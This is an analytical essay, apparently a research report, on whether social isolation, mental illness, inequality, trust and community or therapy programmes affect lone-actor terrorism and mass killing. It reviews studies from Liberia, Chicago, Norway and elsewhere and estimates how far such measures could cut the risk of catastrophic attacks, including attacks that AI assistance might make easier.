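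A person with few friends can still have extremist contacts, and the lack of friends may lead to those contacts. Kenyon and colleagues describe "peripheral" lone actors, who absorb a movement's beliefs but never win full acceptance from its members, and "embedded" ones, who have the members' respect but choose to attack alone. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, was peripheral. Craciunas and Muro recount that he tried to fit into several far-right groups and online circles, failed, and invented an organisation with himself as the only member. A friend outside those circles might have helped someone like Breivik, but acceptance by the extremists might have made him more dangerous.

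Lankford and Silva provide the best evidence that isolation matters once someone has become an attacker. They compared 56 isolated shooters with 67 who were not isolated. The isolated shooters were more often unemployed (75% against 58%) and single (88% against 54%). They were also more likely to have mental health problems, seek fame and take an interest in earlier massacres, and they killed more people on average (9.5 against 6.5).

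Lankford and Silva suggest that isolation and mental illness aggravate each other, and that some people cope by turning to prejudice, fantasies of fame or online communities that admire killers. When these don't help, a few start planning an attack. Lankford and Silva say this sequence still needs testing.

The comparison cannot show that isolation causes attacks, because everyone in it was an attacker. The database also gave particular weight to a recent loss of social connections, but planning a massacre could itself cause that loss, since the planner may well withdraw from friends to hide it. The difference in deaths is barely statistically significant, and with groups this small, one exceptionally deadly attack could account for much of it.

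### Mental illness

The other common explanation is mental illness, which often occurs together with isolation. In the European sample, half of the perpetrators with signs of a mental disorder were isolated, compared with 17% of the rest.

For terrorists in general, the research does not support a link between mental illness and terrorism. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, reviewed 73 samples containing 13,648 people. They reason that if mental illness contributes to terrorism, it should be more common among terrorists than among comparable members of the public, it should begin before the terrorism does, and there should be a plausible explanation of how it leads to terrorism. In the 18 samples that reported diagnoses, 17.4% of terrorists had had a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29%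 of the general population.

Ten studies looked at psychological problems that began before the person joined in terrorism or came to the attention of the authorities. The pooled lifetime rate was 27.8% (95% confidence interval 20.9% to 35.9%). This is not directly comparable with the 29% for the public, which counts only diagnosed disorders, because it covers any psychological problem. Nine more studies compared terrorists with other groups, and their results ranged from somewhat lower odds of mental health difficulties (an odds ratio of 0.68) to about three times the odds (3.13). Sarma and colleagues rated every study at high risk of bias, partly because many relied on press and court reports, which may leave out a defendant's medical history.

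Lone actors may be an exception, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Kenyon and colleagues put the rate of mental illness among them at around 40%. They also cite Corner, Gill and Mason, who found more schizophrenia, delusional disorder and autism among lone actors than in the general population, and less mental disorder than expected among terrorists in groups. Craciunas and Muro suggest one reason is that some groups impose almost military requirements on recruits and turn unstable people away. An average over all terrorists would then look normal because it mixes unusually healthy group members with less healthy lone actors.

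Mental disorder is only modestly more common among lone actors than among adults in general. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker found signs of a disorder in 35% of their cases, compared with a World Health Organization estimate that 27% of European adults had one in the previous year. They warn against treating people who seek psychological help as suspects, which would find hardly any terrorists and might deter people from getting treatment.

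### Why a tenfold risk is still a tiny one

A trait that is common among attackers is nearly useless for identifying them if it is also common among everyone else. A trait's base rate is how common it is in the whole population, and for a long time nobody had measured base rates for the supposed warning signs of terrorism. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of an online survey panel in Britain, the United States and Western Europe.

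No single factor separated the terrorists from the ordinary respondents. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, military experience and no job, but the respondents more often reported chronic stress, childhood bullying, money problems, troubled relationships and being ignored by someone important to them. Respondents reported an average of 5.3 of the less sensitive stressful events on the list in the past year, compared with 3.2 recorded for terrorists in the build-up to their attacks. Part of this gap comes from the method, since people remember a broken promise when asked about it but newspapers rarely report one. Clemmow and colleagues also found that 12.8% of the public expressed some support for violence.

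A worked example shows what this means for prevention. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, roughly as many as the United States, and 10% of them are isolated. Five people a year commit a public mass shooting, which is about the average in Lankford and Silva's data. Suppose too that isolation makes a person ten times as likely to do so. If r is the yearly risk for someone who is not isolated, then

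225,000,000 × r + 25,000,000 × 10r = 5

This makes r about 1 in 95 million, and the risk for an isolated person about 1 in 9.5 million. Isolated people would commit 2.6 of the five attacks each year, or 53%, which is also the share of isolated people in Gill and colleagues' sample. That sample would therefore imply a roughly tenfold effect if a tenth of the population were isolated, but only a 4.5-fold effect if a fifth were.

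In any year, nearly all of the 25 million isolated people would harm nobody. Ending the isolation of a million of them, chosen at random, would prevent about one attack every ten years. Ending it for all 25 million would reduce attacks from 5 a year to 2.6, but only if isolation caused all of the extra risk. The number of attackers would then fall by slightly less than half. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a cut of that size greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe while attacks are very hard, but barely reduces it once they become easy.

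These numbers are a stronger argument against searching for dangerous individuals than against helping everyone. A test that wrongly flagged just 1% of isolated people would produce 250,000 false alarms to find two or three attackers. A youth club or a visiting service for lonely people can help without identifying which members would otherwise have killed someone. But at $100 a person, reaching all 25 million would cost about $1 billion for each shooting prevented, which makes sense only because relieving loneliness is worth doing anyway.

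### The chemical and biological cases

Mass shooters used weapons that almost any adult in their country could learn to operate. People who have tried to kill with chemical or biological agents are a closer match to catastrophic misuse, and most of them did not act alone. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises 458 incidents of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism between 1990 and 2011, recorded in a University of Maryland database. Lone actors and small unaffiliated cells made up 14% of the perpetrators.

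The proportion of lone actors depends on the movement. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* reports that most such plots on the far right have come from lone actors. Few incidents of any kind came close to mass murder, and many never got past an attempt to obtain a weapon.

The picture of the friendless outcast poorly fits Aum Shinrikyo, the tightly knit cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult had around 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of whom had handed over their property, cut off contact with their families and moved into its communes. Its recruits included university-trained scientists and doctors with good prospects. They brought skills that ordinary members lacked, although the group's attempts to use biological weapons failed.

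The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, built a commune for several thousand people in rural Oregon in the early 1980s. In 1984 a small circle of its leaders gave 751 people in a nearby town food poisoning to test a plan to keep local residents from voting in a county election. Nobody died. One of the organisers was a nurse who ran the commune's medical services, so this group also had a trained person it could trust.

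Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, had worked at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory for two decades. He was married with two children and belonged to his church's music group. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a committee of scientists later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, his career, family and church were not enough to stop him. He also had a long history of serious psychological problems, for which he had been treated.

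Expert assessments point to similar kinds of people. START's *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (2014) ranked the most likely perpetrators of a chemical or biological attack meant to cause at least 50 casualties, using a qualitative study, statistical models and outside specialists' judgement. Jihadist groups took half or more of the top ten places under each method. The report also highlighted apocalyptic sects, right-wing extremists and disgruntled lone actors, especially technicians and scientists with inside access. Disgruntled scientists ranked much higher for biological attacks than for chemical ones.

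Three cases are too few to show that isolation is harmless, and all three are famous because the attackers managed to hurt people, which required skill. Isolated people without training may have wanted to do the same and failed, leaving little or no record. The studies of shooters and lone terrorists are better evidence about motive than the chemical and biological cases, which mostly show who had the ability.

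### How close ties can produce violence

The Aum and Rajneeshee cases also suggest that more community doesn't always mean less danger. The review of 78 studies reduced its nine risk factors to five mechanisms. Two of these, socialisation and small-group dynamics, work through relationships. Another is moral disengagement, in which people come to see a harmful act as acceptable or even good.

A lone attacker has to find the motive, the skill and the nerve without the kind of support that Aum gave its members. Recruits who had given up family and property depended on the group for a home, friends and a sense of purpose, and had nobody outside it to object when its teachings became violent. Shoko Asahara, the leader, taught that killing could benefit the victim's soul. Leaving was dangerous. In 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to quit. The members who worked on weapons trusted one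 another to keep the work secret, and because the work was divided, each could see their own part as a technical job.

Belonging may explain why people join violent movements better than it explains why they kill. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* compared 21 jihadists whose offences were related to homicide with 30 whose offences were not. The records listed comradeship or group belonging as a motive for half of the non-homicide group but only 10% of the homicide group. But they had no information about this motive for 15 of the 21 homicide offenders, so the difference could easily be an artefact of missing data.

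Social cohesion as a defence against mass violence therefore has to mean ties outside a person's own group, so that members stay close to relatives, colleagues and neighbours who do not share the group's beliefs. Aum's communes would have scored very well on a measure of how many close friends people have, or how much they trust them. A measure of trust in public institutions would have distinguished the communes from an ordinary village, but a government cannot easily create that trust among people who joined a sect because they reject the rest of society.

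### Violence without an ideology

Some recent attackers had no cause, or had pieced one together from fragments. Craciunas and Muro cite the 17-year-old who murdered three children in Southport, England, in 2024. He had a small amount of the poison ricin, but he left no manifesto and gave no motive. They consider the attack closer to a school shooting than to terrorism. Since 2025 the FBI and US prosecutors have used the label "nihilistic violent extremists" for people whose aims come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. Such people closely resemble Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, though so far they have had much weaker weapons.

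The boundary with ordinary terrorism is hard to draw. The student who carried out the 2007 school shooting at Jokela, Finland, had been bullied for years, but he also wrote of a revolution against "the system". Among the European lone actors, de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker put people with such vague or self-invented beliefs in a residual category. In that category, 70% showed signs of mental disorder, compared with 24% of the religiously inspired attackers and 28% of the right-wing ones. De Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker add that journalists may look harder for mental illness when they can find no political motive, and that some religious and extremist communities avoid talking about mental illness.

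Lankford and Silva's figures suggest that a fascination with violence is at least as common as ideology among American mass shooters. Across their two groups, 45 of the 123 shooters had shown an interest in past mass violence, 36 had extreme ideological interests and 32 sought fame. Isolated shooters were about twice as likely as the others to have studied earlier attacks or to want fame, but the data don't show that they were any more likely to hold extreme beliefs.

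Attackers of this kind are in some ways the best candidates for social prevention, because many are young, isolated and visibly unwell, and they have no movement supplying them with comrades and arguments. But some standard remedies do not work on them. They have no political demands that a settlement could meet, and no doctrine that a respected imam or a former neo-Nazi could argue them out of. That leaves ordinary help with loneliness, illness and humiliation, which has to reach a very large number of people for each one who would otherwise have killed.

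### How AI could change who attacks

Until now, lone attackers have mostly been limited by what they could do. Spaaij attributed the low death tolls of their attacks to a gap between intention and capability. Kenyon and colleagues attribute this gap to less money, less expertise and a lack of help with planning or surveillance. Many lone actors with a diagnosed mental illness still planned carefully over long periods, but they lacked the knowledge and assistance that a group provides.

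AI could supply some of that, as Amodei fears, and people whom a terrorist group might reject as odd or unreliable could still use it. AI could not supply money, materials, a laboratory or hands-on skill, so it would make less difference to attacks that depend heavily on those. Groups would benefit too, but a group that already has a chemist would gain less from expert advice than a person who doesn't know one.

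Ackerman and Pinson anticipated this kind of shift before modern AI existed. In *Gauging the Threat* (2013), they thought lone attackers could become the biggest danger as technology made chemical and biological agents easier to acquire. Kenyon and colleagues mention a survey of 60 experts who were split on whether a lone actor would kill 100,000 people in a single attack before 2050.

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) finds that lone actors and small cells largely fit their CBRN ambitions to their abilities and tend to have narrower, more personal motives than large organisations do. This gives some hope that many of them do not want mass death. But people who limit their plans to what they think they can achieve may attempt more if they become more capable, so their modest past plans are weak evidence of what they would do with expert help.

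If AI increases lone actors' success rate by a larger factor than groups', lone actors will commit a larger share of successful chemical and biological attacks. Suppose that lone actors now commit 14 of every 100 successful attacks and groups commit 86, in line with START's proportions for perpetrators. If AI made lone actors ten times as successful and groups twice as successful, both invented multipliers, the total would rise to 312, of which lone actors would commit 140, or 45%.

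A social programme that halved the number of lone actors would have prevented 7% of attacks before AI and would prevent 22% afterward. The share would roughly triple because more of the attacks would come from the isolated people the programme was designed to help. Even with the programme, there would be 242 attacks after AI for every 100 before it.

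## Do trust, welfare and community programmes reduce political violence?

Nobody has measured whether any social policy reduces the number of people who want to cause mass death. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of terrorism between countries, evaluations of counter-extremism programmes, and trials of therapy for violent young men. In the most encouraging of these studies, violence fell by 50–80%. A reduction of that size would be very valuable while catastrophic attacks remain hard to carry out, but if such attacks became easy, safety would require a far larger, thousandfold reduction.

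### Welfare and inequality across countries

A generous welfare state might reduce terrorism by relieving the poverty and insecurity that extremist movements exploit. *On Welfare and Terror* (Burgoon, 2006) found that countries making a greater welfare effort had fewer terrorist incidents on their soil. Their citizens also committed less transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. In data pooled from several years, this second link held for several measures of welfare effort.

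Tim Krieger and Daniel Meierrieks's 2010 paper *Terrorism in the Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* covers fifteen Western European countries between 1980 and 2003. Higher spending on health, unemployment benefits and help with finding work was associated with less home-grown terrorism, but higher spending on public housing was not. Separatist conflicts in Northern Ireland, the Basque Country and Corsica produced much of Western Europe's terrorism in those years. In a sample this small, a few such conflicts could create or hide a link between terrorism and almost any kind of spending.

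In a later and much larger study, *Income inequality, redistribution and domestic terrorism* (2019), Krieger and Meierrieks compared 113 countries from 1984 to 2012. They measured inequality after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). They counted only domestic attacks, in which both attackers and victims come from the country attacked. After they adjusted for population, income per head, democracy, civil war and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, each extra Gini point was associated with 7.4% more attacks. For an otherwise average country, their model predicts 4.1 attacks a year at a Gini of 30, 5.8 at the sample average of 38, and 9.5 at 50.

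They also estimated the effect of redistribution, which they measured by dividing each country's Gini before taxes and benefits by its Gini after them. The model predicts 9.1 attacks a year in a country that redistributes nothing and 3.7 in one that removes a third of its inequality. However, countries that redistributed more did not have significantly fewer victims. This is an important weakness here, because a policy that prevented many small bombings but no large ones would do little about catastrophic misuse.

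Krieger and Meierrieks illustrate the result with Canada and Argentina. Redistribution reduced Canada's Gini from 45.5 to about 30, and the country had 24 attacks in the whole period. Argentina started from almost the same level but reduced its Gini only to 42.5, and it had nearly 300 attacks. Argentina also emerged from a military dictatorship in 1983 and later went through hyperinflation and an economic collapse, so redistribution was far from the only difference between the two countries.

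Inequality seems to affect terrorism partly through bad government. More unequal countries had more corruption, weaker rule of law and more human rights abuses, and each of these was associated with more terrorism. Krieger and Meierrieks found no similar effect through education or investment, and income per head was not consistently related to terrorism. This fits Welner's view that terrorists recruit people who are alienated rather than merely poor. If Welner is right, honest courts may prevent more attacks than cash benefits do.

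Studies disagree about whether inequality is consistently linked to terrorism. Krieger and Meierrieks cite work by Enders, Hoover and Sandler in which inequality was associated with more terrorism before 1993, when left-wing groups were very active, but not afterward, when religious terrorism became more prominent. Krieger and Meierrieks found the link both during and after the Cold War. The disagreement matters because a government can address a left-wing group's complaint about unfair incomes, but tax reform would not satisfy a sect that wants the world to end.

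### Trust across countries

Trust between people is closer to what most people mean by social cohesion than welfare spending is. Shamaileh's *Trust and Terror* proposes a reason trust might prevent terrorism. A person with a political grievance can join a mass protest or a small violent group. The protest will work only if thousands of strangers join, so someone who distrusts strangers will think it hopeless and turn to the few people they trust.

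Shamaileh distinguishes generalised trust, which extends to strangers, from particularised trust, which covers only people close to oneself. In a survey, 6,190 people in Algeria, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco and the Palestinian territories were asked whether attacks on civilians were justified as resistance to the American occupation of Iraq. Shamaileh estimates that about 29% of people who distrusted strangers would agree, compared with about 25% of those who trusted them. Particularised trust, by contrast, went with more support for such attacks. The difference is small, but the pattern is consistent with what happened in Aum Shinrikyo's closed communes.

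Shamaileh compared survey answers about trust with the number of domestic terrorist incidents in about 108 countries from 2000 to 2009. Countries in which less than a quarter of people trusted others had nearly 40 more incidents over the decade than the rest. But trust alone accounted for less than 2% of the variation between countries, and many distrustful countries had hardly any terrorism.

Terrorism could also cause low trust. *How Fear Drives Us Apart* (Godefroidt and Langer, 2020) combined the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries, with information about each country. It found that fear of future attacks damaged trust more than past attacks did, especially in democracies and among people who often watched television news. A country might therefore lose trust because its citizens expect terrorism, even if distrust did not contribute to the terrorism.

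Shamaileh tried to deal with this problem by using population density, internet capacity and ethnic diversity as instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects trust and affects terrorism only through trust, so any terrorism it predicts must be due to trust. With this method, each additional percentage point of people who trust others was associated with 3.2 fewer attacks over the decade. The estimate is very uncertain. For a ten-point rise, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to about 63 fewer attacks, more than the 46.5 attacks the average country had.

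The instruments are also questionable. Krieger and Meierrieks found that densely populated countries had more domestic terrorism even after controlling for inequality and several other causes. If density affects terrorism directly, perhaps because crowded places offer more targets, then Shamaileh's method attributes some of that effect to trust. Shamaileh's study is a reason to take trust seriously, but the figure of 3.2 is too unreliable to base plans on.

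Krieger and Meierrieks faced a similar difficulty, since terrorism can increase inequality, for example by moving public money from welfare to security. They tried three instruments in turn: inequality ten years earlier, the share of middle-aged people in the working-age population, and agriculture's share of the economy. The link between inequality and terrorism held with each one. Each instrument is open to doubt, but their weaknesses differ, so this result is more robust than the one for trust. Their estimates for redistribution lacked this safeguard.

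### Attitudes and acts

Surveys can examine individuals directly, unlike national averages. *Radicalization in Context* (Joshi, Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess) analysed the answers of 59,758 adults in 53 countries to a question about whether terrorism is ever justifiable. It estimated how the odds of saying that terrorism can be justifiable change with a rise of one standard deviation in each of many characteristics, holding the others constant. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile.

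| Characteristic | Change in the odds of calling terrorism justifiable |
|---|---|
| Going without food, medicine, safe shelter or money for necessities | 17% higher |
| Higher household income | 12% higher |
| Belonging (feeling close to one's community, country and the world) | 10% lower |
| Feeling in control of one's life | 10% lower |
| Thinking it important to live in a democracy | 19% lower |
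| Distrust of other people | No reliable difference |

These effects are small. If 20% of a country's people thought terrorism was sometimes justifiable, raising everyone's sense of belonging by one standard deviation would lower that to about 18%, assuming that belonging caused the difference. The results also fit poorly with a simple theory that material security reduces acceptance of terrorism, because severe hardship and higher income were both associated with more acceptance.

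The result for distrust seems to contradict Shamaileh's, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Joshi and colleagues combined distrust of family, neighbours, religious groups and strangers into one score. If trust in strangers reduces support for terrorism and trust in one's own circle increases it, as Shamaileh found, the two effects could cancel out in that score.

The larger problem is that the survey measured opinions. Respondents rated terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and Joshi and colleagues counted everyone who chose 2 or more. Someone who chose 2 may have been thinking of a historical resistance movement. Hundreds of millions of adults worldwide would probably be counted, and hardly any of them will ever attack anybody. A policy could move many of them from 2 to 1 without affecting the few who are preparing to kill.

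The attack counts have a different limitation, because groups, not lone actors, committed nearly all of the attacks. If social trust had stopped every lone attacker but had no effect on groups, the national totals would barely have changed. The totals would have fallen a lot if trust had discouraged only people who join insurgent movements, even though this would not have reduced the risk from a solitary person who wants mass death. Shamaileh's theory concerns the choice between violence and peaceful protest, so it is hard to apply to a person who has no political demand.

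### Norway in 2011

Norway had nearly everything these studies would recommend when Anders Breivik killed 77 people there on 22 July 2011. Inequality was low, welfare was generous, and Norwegians usually rank at or near the top of international trust surveys, with about three-quarters saying that most people can be trusted. Relative to population, the attack was equivalent to one killing about 4,800 people in the United States, considerably more than died on 11 September 2001.

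This case shows that even a very cohesive society can contain someone who wants to commit mass murder. If three-quarters of Norwegians trusted other people, nearly a million adults did not, and a national average can hide a group that large.

But one attack in Norway cannot show that trust made no difference. When an event has happened once, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of such events runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so we cannot tell whether high trust halved Norway's risk or doubled it. People also choose Norway as an example because the attack happened there, and they rarely mention trusting countries that had no such attack.

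In Norway, surveys by Wollebæk and colleagues found that trust in other people and in institutions was higher a few weeks after the attack than it had been that spring. Godefroidt and Langer's finding about fear is an average, and a society that starts with a lot of trust may be able to avoid the usual loss of trust. This suggests that cohesion can make a society more resilient.

### Programmes against extremism

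Governments cannot quickly raise trust to Norway's level, but they can pay for programmes that help particular people or neighbourhoods. They have funded many since 2001, usually under the name "countering violent extremism". These programmes include mentoring, religious guidance, youth work and projects that bring different communities together.

*Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* (2024) reviewed 74 evaluations published up to 2020. About a third rated the programme a success, 55% a limited success and 8% a failure. These verdicts came mostly from people who ran the programme, had a stake in it or had evaluated it, so the true success rate could be lower. Some programmes made things worse by leaving participants feeling stigmatised.

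The review suggests judging such programmes by whether people gain a stronger sense of belonging, more trust and better critical thinking. These outcomes are worth measuring, but a programme could improve all of them without preventing any violence. Counting greater belonging as success assumes that belonging reduces violence, which is what the evaluation needs to test.

Police forces have tried to reduce isolation and build trust by working with community groups. *Police programs that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism* (2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, searched 2,273 records for studies that compared such a programme with something else, and found only one.

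That study evaluated a Muslim-led project in the United States in 2015 that offered community education, links between local agencies and volunteering across cultures. The evaluators compared participants with similar people who had not taken part, 191 people in all. For six of the nine outcomes, the confidence interval included zero, so the project may have had no effect on them. On one of the other three, participants did worse, as they were less likely to say that they made friends with people of other races. The people in the study were already active in their communities and on good terms with the police, so they are a poor guide to how an alienated person would respond. It is unclear whether all the participants took part in the activities that involved police. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether such programmes work.

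Other programmes focus on people who already seem at risk. Under case management, staff assess a person's needs, draw up a plan, and arrange whatever help seems suitable, such as a mentor, therapy or housing. This is the most promising design in theory, since people come to violence by different routes. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) found 47 relevant studies, but none used a design strong enough to show whether case management reduced radicalisation. The studies mostly described how staff delivered the help and what got in their way. The review also covered work against other kinds of violence, where earlier reviews of mentoring and of multi-systemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves a young person's family, school and neighbourhood, had produced mixed results.

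*Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a December 2025 review by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, covered people aged 19 and under who were not in the criminal justice system. It included 29 studies, and again only one provided evidence on effectiveness. That study, by Kolbe, compared at-risk young people who attended a group programme with others who also received individual support at home. Those with home support were much less likely to join a violent extremist group (odds ratio 0.18).

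This is the best result in the field, and it measures what people did rather than what they said they believed. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a 27-fold reduction in the odds of joining to a reduction of only a tenth. The reviewers also judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. They add, reasonably, that a lack of evidence does not mean the programmes fail or that prosecuting young people would work better.

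Better evaluations would help with some of this, but none could directly measure whether a programme prevents mass killing. In the example from the previous section, an isolated adult had a yearly chance of about 1 in 9.5 million of committing a public mass shooting. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a programme that halved this risk, researchers would need about 450 million person-years in the programme and as many again in a comparison group. Even if all 25 million isolated adults in the country took part, half in each group, the trial would take 36 years. Researchers therefore have to study either attitudes or more common kinds of violence.

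### Therapy for violent young men

Trials of therapy for ordinary violence provide much stronger evidence that people can change. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts that lead them into trouble and to practise reacting differently. A young man who takes a stare as an insult might learn to pause and consider other explanations instead of starting a fight.

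The longest-running trial took place in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, followed 999 men who had been involved in crime and violence, about a third of them former fighters from the country's civil wars. The government and the United Nations worried that such men might join riots, election violence or mercenary groups. Lotteries assigned the men to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Most of the session leaders were former fighters or criminals.

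Ten years later, the men who had received both therapy and cash scored 0.25 standard deviations lower than the control group on an index of antisocial behaviour, which covered acts such as theft, drug dealing, fighting and carrying weapons. Therapy alone reduced the score by 0.20 standard deviations, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Cash alone had no clear effect. Men in each of the two therapy groups reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the control group. Blattman and colleagues estimate that the average man who received both therapy and cash committed 200 fewer crimes over the decade. The combined programme cost $530 per person, or less than $3 for each crime prevented.

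Almost none of the experts surveyed beforehand expected therapy alone to have any effect after ten years. The benefits were concentrated in the men who had been most violent and criminal at the start. Among the worst quarter of them, therapy with cash reduced the score by 1.25 standard deviations, while the effect on the rest was close to zero. This is the best evidence that social programmes can work on very dangerous people, contrary to a common assumption.

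The trial measured behaviour only by what the men reported, and men who had been through therapy might have learned what to say. To check, a Liberian researcher got to know 240 of the men over several days after the one-year survey. The researcher's conclusions about theft, drug use, gambling and homelessness matched the men's answers about 80% of the time, and the treated men were not clearly more likely to hide things. The therapy did not measurably reduce violent deaths, most of which happened when mobs killed suspected thieves.

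Trials in Chicago could use police records instead. *Preventing Youth Violence and Dropout* reports a trial in which 2,740 boys from high-crime neighbourhoods had a chance of a place in Becoming a Man, a school programme based on CBT, along with after-school activities. About half of those offered a place took part, attending 13 sessions on average. Participants had 44% fewer arrests for violent crime during the programme year. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Sara Heller and others combined this trial with a second one and found that violent-crime arrests fell by 45% to 50%. Blattman and colleagues note that the effect on arrests faded soon after the programme ended, so the ten-year result from Liberia may not be typical.

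The Chicago trial most relevant to killing is READI, which offered men an 18-month job and CBT. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) used a lottery to decide which of 2,456 men would receive the offer. The men averaged 17 previous arrests, and 35% had already been shot, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023). After 20 months, READI had not significantly reduced the combined measure of serious violence that the researchers had chosen in advance. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, this could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Arrests for other serious violence rose slightly.

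The results were much clearer for men referred by community outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were 43% less likely to be shot or killed. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers had planned to examine this group separately. The decline was greatest among outreach referrals whom a computer model also classified as high-risk. Outreach workers seem to have used local knowledge to find men who would respond to help, and the model seems to have identified those with the most violence to prevent.

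### How much of this would carry over?

A programme like READI can pay for itself because gun violence is so common among the men it serves. It cut arrests for shootings and homicides by 65%, which meant about 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, or one for every 45. If the same programme cut public mass shootings among isolated adults by the same proportion, it would have to treat about 15 million people for a year to prevent one attack.

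In Liberia, the therapy made men more patient and probably improved their self-control, but Blattman and colleagues found no evidence that it changed their values, their sense of who they were or the company they kept. A robbery or a knife fight often begins with an impulse, so self-control is enough to prevent it. But a catastrophic attack takes long preparation, and patience and planning would help someone who still wanted to carry it out.

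The table applies the best study results to three of the starting points in the earlier probability model. It generously assumes that the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe would fall by the same proportion as the violence in each study. It also treats the youth programme's odds ratio as a risk ratio and uses each study's central estimate without adjustment.

| Result | Reduction | Yearly risk, from 7.7% | Yearly risk, from 55% | Yearly risk, from 99.97% |
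|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a Man, first trial | 44% | 4.4% | 36% | 98.9% |
| Gini falls from 50 to 30 (Krieger and Meierrieks) | 57% | 3.4% | 29% | 96.8% |
| READI, all participants (Bhatt and colleagues) | 65% | 2.8% | 24% | 93.9% |
| READI, outreach referrals (Bhatt and colleagues) | 79% | 1.7% | 15% | 81.4% |
| Home support for at-risk youth (Lewis and colleagues) | 82% | 1.4% | 13% | 76.5% |

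These are excellent results if attacks are hard, because cutting the yearly risk from 7.7% to 1.7% would make the average wait for a catastrophe almost five times as long. But if attacks are easy, a catastrophe within the year remains more likely than not even with the most effective programme.

Expanding a single measure would not achieve the thousandfold cut needed in that case. On Krieger and Meierrieks's estimate, inequality would have to fall by 97 points on the 100-point Gini scale. Going from average inequality to perfect equality would give a fifteenfold reduction, and this applies their formula far outside the range of real countries. Combining different measures helps more, because their effects multiply if they work independently. Together, the fall in inequality in the table and the result for READI's outreach referrals would cut the number of willing people elevenfold, which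 would still leave a 52% yearly risk in the last column.

The percentages from Chicago also describe only the men who took part. Of those offered a place in READI, 45% never attended, despite persistent efforts by outreach workers. If would-be mass killers were equally reluctant, a therapy that cured everyone who attended would reduce their number by only 55%. A thousandfold reduction would require a programme to miss at most one would-be mass killer in a thousand, across all countries.

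Recruiters would also need to know where to find potential attackers. Recruiters in Monrovia went to places and groups with a reputation for crime, and those in Chicago used outreach workers, jails and arrest records. Those methods would miss many lone attackers, since 59% of the lone terrorists Gill and colleagues studied had no criminal conviction.

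## Can families and communities spot an attacker in time?

Therapy and welfare try to change what people want. Close communities could also prevent attacks if the people around an attacker notice warning signs and alert somebody who can stop the attack. This would lower willing attackers' chance of success, the s in the earlier probability model, without reducing their number. It works only if the attacker gives something away, somebody who notices reports it, and the authorities act. A children's helpline and a school both raised the alarm years before the Southport murders of 2024, but the attack still happened.

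### What attackers give away

Leakage is an attacker's disclosure of intent to other people before the attack, such as through a threat, a boast or an online post. It isn't always deliberate. Gill and colleagues studied 119 lone-actor terrorists. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58%, somebody knew about the preparations.

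These figures overstate how many lone attackers relatives, or anyone else, could catch in time. The sample includes people convicted of planning attacks they never carried out, and police may have caught some of them because they talked, so leakage may be less common among completed attacks. The researchers also worked backward from known attackers, and hindsight makes warnings easier to recognize. Before an attack, a remark that everyone will be sorry one day sounds like ordinary anger.

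Whether a remark reaches the police also depends on who hears it. Court records of 31 American cases inspired by Islamic State, from 2014 to 2019, show that offenders tended to express general support for violence in public and online, but more often shared their intentions and plans in conversation with people they took to be fellow supporters. Real supporters are unlikely to call the police, although some of these listeners were undercover FBI agents.

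The biggest difficulty is that many people voice violent intent and never act on it. The country in the earlier example has 250 million adults and five public mass shootings a year. If 64% of the shooters told someone, there would be about three genuine warnings a year. If one adult in 10,000 says something equally alarming each year, and somebody reports every case, police would receive 25,000 reports, and about one in 8,000 would concern a real attacker. At 20 hours per report, checking them all would occupy about 300 full-time officers, which a large country could afford. But if one adult in 100 says such things, the same work would take about 29,000 officers. Reports are therefore most useful when they describe something much rarer than anger, such as a chosen target or a hidden weapon.

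Even perfect reporting would have a limited effect on the risk of catastrophe. If family and friends reported all of the 64% and police stopped all of those attackers, successful attacks would fall by nearly two-thirds. As with the similar READI result, a cut of that size would help a great deal while attacks were hard, but very little once they became easy. If family and friends reported half of the cases they knew about and police stopped half of those, successful attacks would fall by 16%.

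### Why people close to an attacker hesitate

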